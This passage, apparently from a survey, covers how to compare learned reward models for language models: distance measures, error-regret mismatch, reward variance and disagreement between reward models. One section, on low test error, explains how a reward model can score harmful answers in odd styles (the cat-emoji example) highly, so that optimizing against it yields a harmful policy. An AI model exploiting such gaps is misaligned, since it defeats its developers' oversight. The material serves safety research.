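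EPIC's trouble with unfamiliar inputs comes from its random draws, which can combine states that never follow one another, such as a household robot in the kitchen one moment and the bedroom the next. DARD, the distance proposed in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, instead draws next states from a model of the environment, so nearly all the steps it scores are physically possible. In two simulated tasks, multi-agent navigation and robot arm control, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. The paper doesn't prove a bound on regret.

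Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance converts each reward function to a standard form, divides it by its size and measures how far apart the results are. Its standard form removes shaping and also ignores how an action's reward is divided among the states it might lead to, provided the average stays the same. For a given environment, Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds:

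- If R₂ ranks one policy at least as high as another, the loss under R₁ from switching to it is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the range of R₁, meaning the difference between the best and worst returns any policy can achieve.
- Some pair of policies that R₂ ranks this way has a loss under R₁ of at least another constant times the same product.

A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC's up to constant factors.

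#### The dispute over EPIC

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC lacks the guarantees that matter. They accept its upper bound on regret and extend it to more policies, but object that the bound scales with the size of the reward function rather than the range of achievable returns. The size can be far larger than the range, so a loss that is negligible relative to the size may be nearly everything a policy could have gained. They also prove that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment, so it can't provide a lower bound on regret.

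The EPIC paper had already acknowledged the lack of a lower bound, and noted that no distance could provide one for arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same and regret is zero for any two reward functions. EPIC is meant to hold across environments, while STARC is tied to one. Adam Gleave, the first author of the EPIC paper, is also an author of *STARC*, which revises the earlier work more than it disputes it.

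The objection about size is persuasive for reward models. When most of the variance in a model's scores is between prompts, the overall size of the scores is large, but a policy can gain only from score differences within each prompt. A bound that scales with overall size would therefore make serious losses look small.

In the same paper, Skalse and colleagues show that DARD does no better. They construct a three-state environment in which two reward functions are both zero on every possible step, yet the DARD distance between them is positive because the calculation still includes some impossible steps.

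STARC has a modest practical advantage over EPIC and DARD. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls the improvement marginal. Sampling error is also a problem in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between a reward function and a shaped version of itself was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimated distance to its exact opposite was 1.71, so the estimates still correctly ranked the shaped version as closer.

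#### What goes wrong with language models

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances for data that include true rewards. Comparing two plausible reward models doesn't require true rewards, but other obstacles remain.

Most of the method is unnecessary here because a reward model scores a whole response at once. Subtracting each prompt's mean score reduces the comparison to a correlation between the two models' scores within prompts, and that correlation depends on which responses are included.

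STARC's guarantees assume a finite environment and cover every policy. The possible responses to a prompt include vast amounts of gibberish that no one would ever see, and learned scores for it are arbitrary. A distance that counted all of it would mostly measure disagreement about gibberish. Sampling from the reference policy avoids this but brings back the Mirage problem. Suppose response c in the three-response example has a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, with b making up the difference. The correlation between r₁ and r₂ is then 0.99, which gives an EPIC-style distance of only 0.08. Yet r₂'s regret is 0.01 at λ = 1 and 4.83 at λ = 0.25.

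No distance that ignores λ can be right in both cases. The constant K in EPIC's bound doesn't fix this, because K can be too large for the bound to be useful. If the best response is 100 tokens long and the reference policy gives each token a probability of one half, K is about 10³⁰.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a bound that does include λ. Optimizing r₁ instead of r₂ changes the average of any third reward function by at most a constant times that function's standard deviation times the root-mean-square difference between r₁ and r₂, both measured on reference-policy samples. In the original three-response example, the bound on r₂'s regret is 0.99 at λ = 4, where the actual regret is 0.09. At λ = 0.5 the bound is about 9.5 million, because the constant can be as large as exp(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest absolute score. An alternative constant in the proof uses the probability of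 the rarest response and lowers the bound to 107, but for a real language model that probability is far too small to help. The bound is therefore informative only when optimization is weak. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use it mainly for a theorem about averaging several reward models.

### Low test error does not guarantee low regret

Held-out accuracy has the same weakness as a distance computed on ordinary responses. A reward model can have low error on its test data, yet the policy optimized for it can score poorly under the true reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls this error-regret mismatch.

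They call a data distribution safe if every reward model whose average error on it is below ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L. They measure regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the data cover every possible response, the distribution is safe for some small enough ε. But the ε that their proof guarantees is proportional to the probability of the least likely response in the data, and they show that it can't be raised by more than a factor of about 1.4. For a language model, the required error is too small to reach in practice.

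If ε is fixed in advance, passing the test does not guarantee low regret. Suppose a policy has a regret of at least L, and its responses together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can then score those responses far too highly, be correct everywhere else, and still pass the test. Optimizing it produces the bad policy. If at least 1/ε policies (100 when ε = 0.01) have a regret of at least L and no two of them share a response, then no data distribution is safe, because none can give all of them enough probability.

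In a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain plenty of refusals and ordinary harmful answers, but hardly any harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could score those answers highly with almost no effect on its test error. Harmful answers can be written in countless other styles, including different languages, and the data can't cover them all.

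A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of the result for the standard recipe, which samples comparisons from the reference policy and penalizes the optimized policy for moving away from it. The recipe is still unsafe if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad response a low enough probability. The low probability makes that response harder for the optimized policy to reach, but it also means that annotators almost never see it, so its score can be badly wrong.

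The tilted-policy formula shows why the second effect can outweigh the first. If all other responses have the same score, a response with probability p gets more than half of the optimized policy's probability once its score exceeds theirs by about λ · log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million response, that lead is 13.8 points at λ = 1 but only 0.7 points at λ = 0.05. The required lead grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so making a response a thousand times rarer adds just 0.35 points at λ = 0.05.

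These worst-case theorems prove that a bad reward model with low test error exists, but they don't give the probability that training will produce one. Neural networks often generalize better than worst-case theory suggests, and Fluri calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use, which seems fair. The results apply more directly to measuring disagreement, because the same mathematics holds when a second plausible reward model replaces the true reward. Two models can each pass the same accuracy test, agree on nearly all ordinary responses and still have a large cross-regret.

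### Equal accuracy, different speeds

All the regrets so far compare fully optimized policies, but developers usually stop reinforcement learning well before that point. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that two equally accurate reward models can change a policy at very different speeds.

Reward variance is the variance of one reward model's scores across the responses a policy gives to a prompt. (Score variance, one of the six measures described earlier, is the variance of several models' scores for a single response.) If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every likely response, the training signal is weak and the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance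 by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't limit reward variance. In a simplified setting where each response has its own adjustable parameter, the paper proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve true quality, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrong is fast. Training with the inaccurate model is fast because it gives one good response a much higher score than all the others. At almost any level of accuracy, training can be fast or slow depending on the reward model.

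The main experiment used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a strong public reward model as the ground truth. It compared five reward models trained on different mixtures of responses from the policy itself and from an existing dataset, with all scores put on the same scale. Three of the five were nearly identical on the usual test, accuracy on the existing dataset (75.8%, 75.4% and 76.2%), but their reward variances were 0.56, 0.44 and 0.31.

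After one pass through the training prompts, ranking the reward models by variance gave the same order as ranking them by how much the policy's score had risen. Variance also had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true quality. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with that rise, partly because the experiment included a perfectly accurate model whose scores Razin and colleagues had deliberately squeezed together. An average of variance and accuracy predicted true quality best, with a correlation of 0.94.

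Early in training, optimizing some of the learned reward models improved true quality faster than optimizing the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from learned models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Among four public reward models tested on several language models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best policies. The best of the four also differed between language models.

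Two reward models can rank every response identically and still produce different policies. In best-of-n, they would always pick the same response, so their cross-regret would be zero. But in a short training run, a model with widely spread scores would change the policy substantially, while one with tightly clustered scores would leave it close to where it started. The tilted-policy formula captures part of this effect, because squeezing a model's scores together is the same as raising λ. The formula doesn't account for stopping early, so a developer who plans a short run should also compare the two models' reward variances on the policy's own responses.

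## Disagreement among models trained on the same preferences

Two reward models trained on the same preference dataset can still rank different responses highest. The random seed may differ between training runs, the dataset is a finite sample of what annotators would say, and the two models may have different starting models (the pretrained language models they were built from). A developer can average out the noise from seeds by training more copies, but this does not remove a bias that all the copies share because they have the same starting model.

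### Separating seed, sample and starting model

The seed sets the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training comparisons. Neither depends on human preferences, so differences between seeds are noise. This noise usually has little effect on accuracy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of cheaper ways to collect preference data, retrained reward models with five seeds. The models' scores on the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), where 1 is perfect, varied by about 0.011 overall but by 0.072 in one part. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's retraining experiment showed that models with similar accuracy can still make different choices.

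The developer could have collected a different dataset, and the same procedure run on it would yield a different but equally valid model. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) treats this as a separate source of disagreement. Retraining on the same dataset with different seeds can't reveal it. For example, if a developer freezes the language model and trains only a linear output layer, the Bradley-Terry loss normally has a single best solution, which every seed reaches if training runs long enough. The resulting models would agree perfectly even if the dataset were far too small to trust.

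The starting model matters most where preference data are sparse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that comparisons do not fully determine a reward model's scores for responses they don't cover. The trained model still scores these responses, and its scores depend heavily on what the starting language model learned in pretraining.

A developer can separate the three sources of disagreement by training a small grid of reward models. Copies that differ only in seed show the training noise. Copies trained on different resamples of the dataset (drawn with replacement, at the original size) add the effect of finite data, and copies with different starting models add the effect of pretraining. Comparing the share of prompts with a different best-of-n winner at each step shows how much each source adds. Most experiments have varied only one source.

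### Ten reward models with the same configuration

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) measured disagreement among ten identically configured reward models. They trained all ten from Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google language model, on about 50,000 comparisons merged from eight public datasets. The models then scored the preferred responses in the Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning categories of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

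The variance of the ten scores for a single response ranged from 3 to 14. In every category, the mean variance was above 4 and the median was above 3. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of two points, which looks large under the Bradley-Terry formula. Banerjee and colleagues then built a training method that changes a policy less where this variance is high.

Prompt constants could have inflated these figures. To check, Banerjee and colleagues computed the variance across models of the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Constants cancel in the gap, so this variance would be zero if the models differed only in their constants. It was substantial in all four categories, so constants can't explain all of the original variance, but this result doesn't show how much they do explain.

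Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the models had learned different preferences. But a difference in scale, which changes the gaps between scores but not the choices, could explain part of the result.

Whether reward models choose different responses depends on the average gap between the two responses' scores, relative to how much that gap varies across models. Suppose the gap is normally distributed across models with a standard deviation of two points. If the average gap is six points, only about one model in 700 reverses the order. If the average gap is one point, 31% of models reverse it, and two models picked at random disagree 43% of the time. The variance is 4 in both cases. Banerjee and colleagues report variances but not how often the ten models chose different responses, so their results fit either case.

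The ten models were also less independent than the description suggests. Banerjee and colleagues trained one full reward model, attached nine more output layers to it, then froze the rest of the model and trained only the ten output layers for half a pass through the data. Because the layers share one language model, the experiment doesn't measure any disagreement that would come from training ten separate ones.

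It may also exaggerate the disagreement it does capture. The learning rate was 0.00001 and fell towards zero over 2,060 steps, so the optimizer could move each weight by only about 0.01. Developers commonly initialize such a layer with random values at least that large. If the nine new layers began that way, much of the variance may be left over from initialization, and longer training would have removed it. So the figures are a poor guide to how much ten separately trained reward models would disagree. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's count of reordered pairs is better evidence about retraining noise, though it comes from a single small model.

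Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models differ more when they start from separately pretrained language models than when only the seed for reward training changes. The starting model is therefore the more important source of disagreement to examine.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had a reward model score every token (a word, word fragment or symbol) in its vocabulary as the answer. Gemma models have about 256,000 tokens and Meta's Llama 3 models have about 128,000. Because the search covers every single-token answer, it finds the highest and lowest scores, which sampling from a policy could miss.

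The study applied the method to ten leading public reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. One developer had trained two of the ten on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "love", along with "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based one put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's went mostly to fragments of computer code.

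Christian and colleagues (2025) compared all ten models with human rankings on a list of more than 7,000 short phrases from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between things, people and ideas. The average Kendall correlation between two reward models on this list was 0.55. This correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely, so two models ordered about 22% of pairs differently on average. The top-ranked phrase was "unconditional love" for five of the ten models, "sports bra" for one, and the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for another.

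These ten models differ in preference data, size, training method and starting model, so the 0.55 doesn't measure disagreement between models trained on the same data. Christian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes by testing which characteristics predicted how closely two models' token rankings matched. Sharing a starting model explained 27% of the variance on its own, according to their follow-up paper. But when they combined the characteristics, similarity of rank on the RewardBench leaderboard accounted for almost all the explanatory power. In the best-fitting combination, the coefficient for leaderboard similarity was 0.69, compared with 0.05 for a shared starting model.

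The two characteristics are hard to separate in this sample because the three highest-ranked models were all built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Ten models yield only 45 pairs, and each model appears in nine of them, so the pairs aren't independent. The 27% is better read as an association than as the share of disagreement that the starting model causes.

### Agency and communion

The follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the "love" and "freedom" contrast on the same ten models, using 54 prompts that varied the wording of the original question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

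The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists developed to measure two broad concerns in language, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "family" and "friendship". For each model and prompt, Christian and colleagues (2026) took the median rank of the words in each category.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Familiarity alone would not explain this reversal, because a model that simply gave high scores to familiar words would rank them highly for both prompts.

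The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) were 0.40 to 0.43, so the two families overlap a great deal. If the ranks follow bell curves, a d of 0.4 means that a random result from the family with the higher average exceeds one from the other family about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the families did not differ.

The difference is also relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens in the full vocabulary. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. But strong optimization would select these top-scoring answers, and only the Llama-based models had agency words among them.

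A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less clear results. As answers to the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher for both questions, which is hard to interpret as a difference in values.

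Size could also explain the difference between the public models, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. To address this, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for the same difference in the starting models and trained their own reward models under matched conditions.

### The implicit reward between two language models

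The first test used the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions, so the difference existed before any reward model training.

They also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. Rearranging the tilted-policy formula gives such a reward for any two language models π₁ and π₂, provided π₁ gives some probability to everything π₂ can produce:

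r₁→₂(x, y) = λ · log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + C(x).

This is the implicit reward from π₁ to π₂. If π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama, ideally optimizing Gemma for this reward with weight λ would turn it into Llama. Neither model needs to have been trained on it. Rafailov and colleagues used the same rearrangement to train a policy without a separate reward model.

The raw formula gives extreme values to tokens that both models almost never produce. Suppose Gemma answers "freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 40%. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.1. For a stray code fragment with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama, the logarithm is 13.8, so the fragment looks like the more important difference. Christian and colleagues (2026) therefore multiplied each logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives "freedom" a score of 0.47 and the fragment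 a score of 0.000007.

A test of whether the weighted score detects real changes compared a Gemma model with a copy fine-tuned to answer with ten words related to authority. The score recovered those words better than the alternatives tested.

In the comparison from the small Gemma model to the small Llama model, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token for "the greatest thing ever". A formatting mark scored lowest and "Love" second lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size. Differences in size therefore can't explain the contrast, although this comparison used only one prompt.

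The weighting makes the score a good description of how two language models differ in ordinary use, but it discards rare responses, which strong optimization can make common. The result also doesn't explain how the lean persists in a reward model. A reward model doesn't keep the language model's last layer, so the lean must persist in the other weights. Christian and colleagues (2026) say that finding out how would require studying the models' internal workings.

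### How much preference data narrows the gap

For the second test, Christian and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and data. They used either the roughly 77,000 comparisons in Skywork, a public dataset, or between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, a larger collection. They repeated the exhaustive token search after every 1,000 training steps.

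In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words, and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words. The ranks settled about a third of the way through training, but part of the gap remained, so more passes over the same comparisons probably would not have closed it.

Training on more comparisons narrowed the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models, but it took roughly 100,000 of them. The choice of dataset made little difference. Many public preference datasets have fewer comparisons than that, including Skywork and the one Banerjee and colleagues used.

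Even 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap for every starting model. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than Gemma-based ones did. Their gap with the other two families remained at the largest data size, and in the Skywork run it seemed to widen during training. Two public reward models from another team, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, also differed widely after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a term that preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

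The 100,000 figure is rough. It comes from two small language models, two groups of words and the "greatest thing ever" prompt. The experiment used fixed seeds, so it doesn't show how much the gap would vary across repeated runs. Christian and colleagues (2026) also trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and updating the whole model might erase more of the starting model's influence. The direction of the effect is much better supported than the threshold, since it matches both the ten public models and the language models' own probabilities.

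### From single words to full responses

Users rarely ask for the greatest thing ever in one word, and annotators rarely compare such answers. The preference data therefore provide little evidence about how to score them, so their scores can depend more on the starting model. The data do cover many features of a full response, such as correctness, tone and format, so one-word tests probably exaggerate how much the starting model matters for ordinary requests. The starting model could still affect which of two otherwise equally good responses scores higher, especially under strong optimization.

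Christian and colleagues (2026) cite the 2025 paper's searches for longer high-scoring answers as preliminary evidence that the results extend beyond single tokens. This evidence is weak. The two- and three-token searches used a single Gemma-based reward model, so they can't show that reward models built from different starting models disagree at that length. The search also replaces tokens one at a time to raise or lower the score, and many of the highest-scoring results were ungrammatical strings that no policy would normally write.

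RewardBench 2 provides better evidence because it uses full responses. For most categories, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, and a reward model is correct if it scores the good one highest. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several starting models on the Tulu and Skywork preference datasets, separately and combined. The table gives the percent accuracy of the best model for each combination.

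| Preference data | Math, Llama 8B | Math, Qwen 7B | Safety, Llama 8B | Safety, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 63.9 | 64.5 | 86.7 | 78.4 |
| Skywork | 66.7 | 71.6 | 92.0 | 83.6 |
| Both | 61.7 | 71.6 | 89.6 | 79.8 |

With the combined data, the two models had almost the same average across all six categories (72.8 for Llama and 73.3 for Qwen), so a developer looking only at the average would consider both plausible. But the Qwen-based model was about ten points better at math, and the Llama-based model was about ten points better at safety. On at least a tenth of the prompts in each of those categories, one model must have chosen the good response and the other a bad one. They probably disagree more often than that, because they can also choose different bad responses.

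Some of this could be noise, since Malik and colleagues selected the best model across seeds and training settings, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that the score in one category can vary by 7.2 points between runs. The math gap almost disappears with the Tulu data. The safety gap is more convincing because it is at least eight points with all three sets of preferences. It also persists with the combined data, which has about 350,000 comparisons, well above the 100,000 that narrowed the gap in one-word answers. Not all of these differences concern values, however. Qwen language models are strong at math, and a reward model built on one may be better at recognizing a correct solution.

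Malik and colleagues also compared how different reward models ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu (a family derived from Llama) each ranked their own family's responses higher than the other reward models did. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. Because every reward model ranked the same responses, differences in quality between the eight language models can't explain it.

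The starting model also affected reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a Tulu policy. Reward models built on a different starting model from the policy's, such as Llama Instruct, often failed to improve the policy even when they scored well on the benchmark. Benchmark scores did predict results well in best-of-16 selection, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. The reinforcement learning result is the most direct evidence that the starting model can change what an optimized policy does, but Malik and colleagues measured average performance on standard tests, not how often two policies answer the same prompt differently.

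## Disagreement among models trained on different preferences

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons learn to predict the same preferences, even if they were built from different starting models, so more data can reduce their disagreement. When the comparisons come from different datasets, the preferences may differ. Each reward model can then predict its own annotators' choices correctly while the two pick opposite responses to the same prompt.

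### How preference datasets differ

Preference datasets differ most obviously in the instructions given to annotators. Annotators judged helpfulness in one part of Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset (HH) and harmlessness in another. If someone asks how to open a locked car without a key, a reward model trained on the helpfulness part will probably score step-by-step directions above a refusal, while one trained on the harmlessness part may do the reverse, even though both fit their training data.

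The choice of responses to compare has a subtler effect. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied two datasets of conversations between people and chatbots, PRISM and Community Alignment. People compared responses from several of 21 language models on the first turn of a PRISM conversation, while all the responses to a prompt in Community Alignment came from one language model. The researchers trained reward models from the same small Llama model on 25 random subsets of each dataset, then measured how much better the reward models predicted a human choice they had trained on than one they hadn't.

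For PRISM, the strongest predictor of this difference was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models had learned the styles of popular language models and did badly on new pairs in which someone preferred a response from an unpopular model. Reward models can't learn that shortcut from Community Alignment. A reward model trained on PRISM and one trained on Community Alignment could therefore choose differently between a plain answer and one in a popular model's style, even if both groups of annotators wanted the same thing.

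The choice of annotators also matters. In Community Alignment, reward models performed much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. These people resembled the others in English proficiency and the topics they discussed, but nearly all had joined in a second round of recruitment that sought less-educated participants. Without that round, the dataset would have contained very few of their choices.

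*Feedback Forensics* (2025) estimates how strongly the choices in a dataset favour a given trait, with 0 meaning no preference. It compares PRISM with votes from a chatbot arena and with MultiPref, a dataset labelled by experts and non-experts.

| The response... | MultiPref | Arena votes | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
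| is more polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| uses more formal language | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The datasets mostly favour the same traits, but to different degrees, which can reverse a choice. Suppose one response is more polite and the other is better structured. If we use the figures as rough weights, PRISM favours the polite response, while MultiPref and the arena votes favour the structured one.

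Some datasets involve no human judgment of the two responses. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, uses one dataset of AI judgments, one of human corrections of a model's errors, and one that pairs a standard response with a version containing a deliberate falsehood. A reward model trained on the third dataset is trained to spot inserted errors but gets little evidence about tone or length. Its choice between two accurate answers may therefore depend mostly on the model it was trained from.

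### Testing reward models on each other's data

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) ran an early cross-dataset test in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained a separate reward model on each of five datasets and tested every model on all five: the two parts of HH, OASST1 (assistant conversations), WebGPT (answers to questions) and Summarize (summaries). They found that training on one dataset could reduce accuracy on the others.

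They then compared these specialists with two ways of combining the data. The table gives percent accuracy for reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Test data | Specialist for that dataset | Average of the five specialists' scores | One model trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 73.1 | 61.9 | 72.1 |
| Harmless | 74.8 | 54.2 | 72.7 |
| OASST1 | 63.6 | 56.2 | 64.6 |
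| WebGPT | 67.1 | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| Summarize | 68.7 | 63.6 | 69.3 |

The single model nearly matched the specialists on HH and beat them on the other three datasets. The result depended on the size of the starting model. With 1.4 billion parameters, the single model averaged 62.4%, against 65.5% for the specialists.

Zeng and colleagues take the poor results from averaging as a sign of conflicting preferences, but there are more mundane explanations. The specialists' scores had very different spreads, so those with the widest spread dominated the average. A summary specialist may also have learned almost nothing about harmlessness, so that its scores add noise. A specialist's accuracy on another dataset suggests opposite preferences only if it is well below 50%, since accuracy near 50% suggests that the specialist learned little that applies there. With a 13-billion-parameter starting model,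 averaging gave 46.0% accuracy on Summarize, which is too low to be chance on 2,000 test pairs. But it gave 63.6% with the 7-billion-parameter model, and a real conflict between annotators shouldn't depend on the size of the starting model.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trained a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on each of three datasets and tested all three models on held-out pairs from each dataset.

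| Test data | Trained on HH | Trained on Skywork | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 72.2% | 61.9% | 58.1% |
| Skywork | 74.0% | 92.6% | 82.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.1% | 71.7% | 81.1% |

On each test set, the model trained on the same dataset did best. The HH model beat the UltraFeedback model by 14 points on HH pairs and lost to it by 10 on UltraFeedback pairs. A developer can therefore use held-out accuracy to rule out one of them only after deciding whose comparisons to test on.

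These accuracies do not determine how often two models disagree, because that also depends on how many mistakes they share. The HH and UltraFeedback models could order anywhere from 14% to 70% of HH pairs differently, and the HH and Skywork models could do so for anywhere from 1% to 57% of UltraFeedback pairs. Researchers who publish cross-accuracies could remove this uncertainty with little extra work by also reporting how often the models pick different responses.

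Low accuracy on another dataset can also come from poor coverage. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) separates coverage from labelling in its test data. It trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts and responses that a single strong reward model had relabelled. Two factors helped explain the differences in accuracy: how well the training comparisons connected to those in the test, and how large the score gaps were. Reddit comparisons had the best coverage, but UltraFeedback's own training data gave higher accuracy because its gaps were much larger.

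In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found similar specialization on RewardBench. UltraFeedback was the best training set for chat, HH for reasoning, and SafeRLHF for safety. Adding more examples often didn't help. So a developer who picks the dataset with the highest overall score is also choosing which kinds of prompts the reward model will handle badly.

### When annotators split

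Annotators often disagree within a dataset too, but most published datasets give only one label per pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes for MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

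The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
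| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other errors | 14% | 24% |

These percentages are rough because the team built the categories from 100 pairs per dataset, and the coders agreed only moderately when the categories were checked on 50 more. It is clearer that most disagreements among annotators involved what people wanted from a response, while a minority involved errors that some annotators had missed or weighed differently.

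Standard reward model training discards information about annotator disagreement. If three of four annotators prefer a response, a majority vote records the same label as if all four had. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on majority labels and examined the probability each model gave to its preferred response. On MultiPref, this probability averaged 0.798 for pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, about the same as the 0.786 for pairs on which no annotator opposed the majority.

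The averages were almost equal even when the model was trained on every vote, at 0.669 for agreed pairs and 0.663 for diverging ones. Training on every vote should help, because the Bradley-Terry loss for a 3–1 split is lowest at a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1, while the loss for a unanimous vote keeps falling as the gap widens. But the model has to predict from the text alone whether people will split on a new pair, and it had not learned to do so. Even a perfect fit would leave some ambiguity, since a 2–2 split and four indifferent annotators both imply a gap of zero.

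They also tested whether a small score gap could identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair ranks as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response did better. The researchers trained it to match the shares of annotators who called a pair a tie, a slight preference or a strong one. Its AUROC was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy. A model that predicts the whole distribution of ratings reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These scores are better than guessing but too low to rely on for individual prompts.

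Language-model judges have the same weakness. The judge in the study named a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed, compared with 73.1% of those where they agreed. A dataset labelled this way would record a clear preference where people disagreed.

Later work suggests the problem extends to the strength of preferences. PRISM participants rated each response, so Verhoeven and colleagues could see how strongly people preferred the winner. The reward models predicted stronger preferences more accurately on pairs they had trained on, but on new pairs the strength made almost no difference except at the extremes.

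### Whose opinions the scores match

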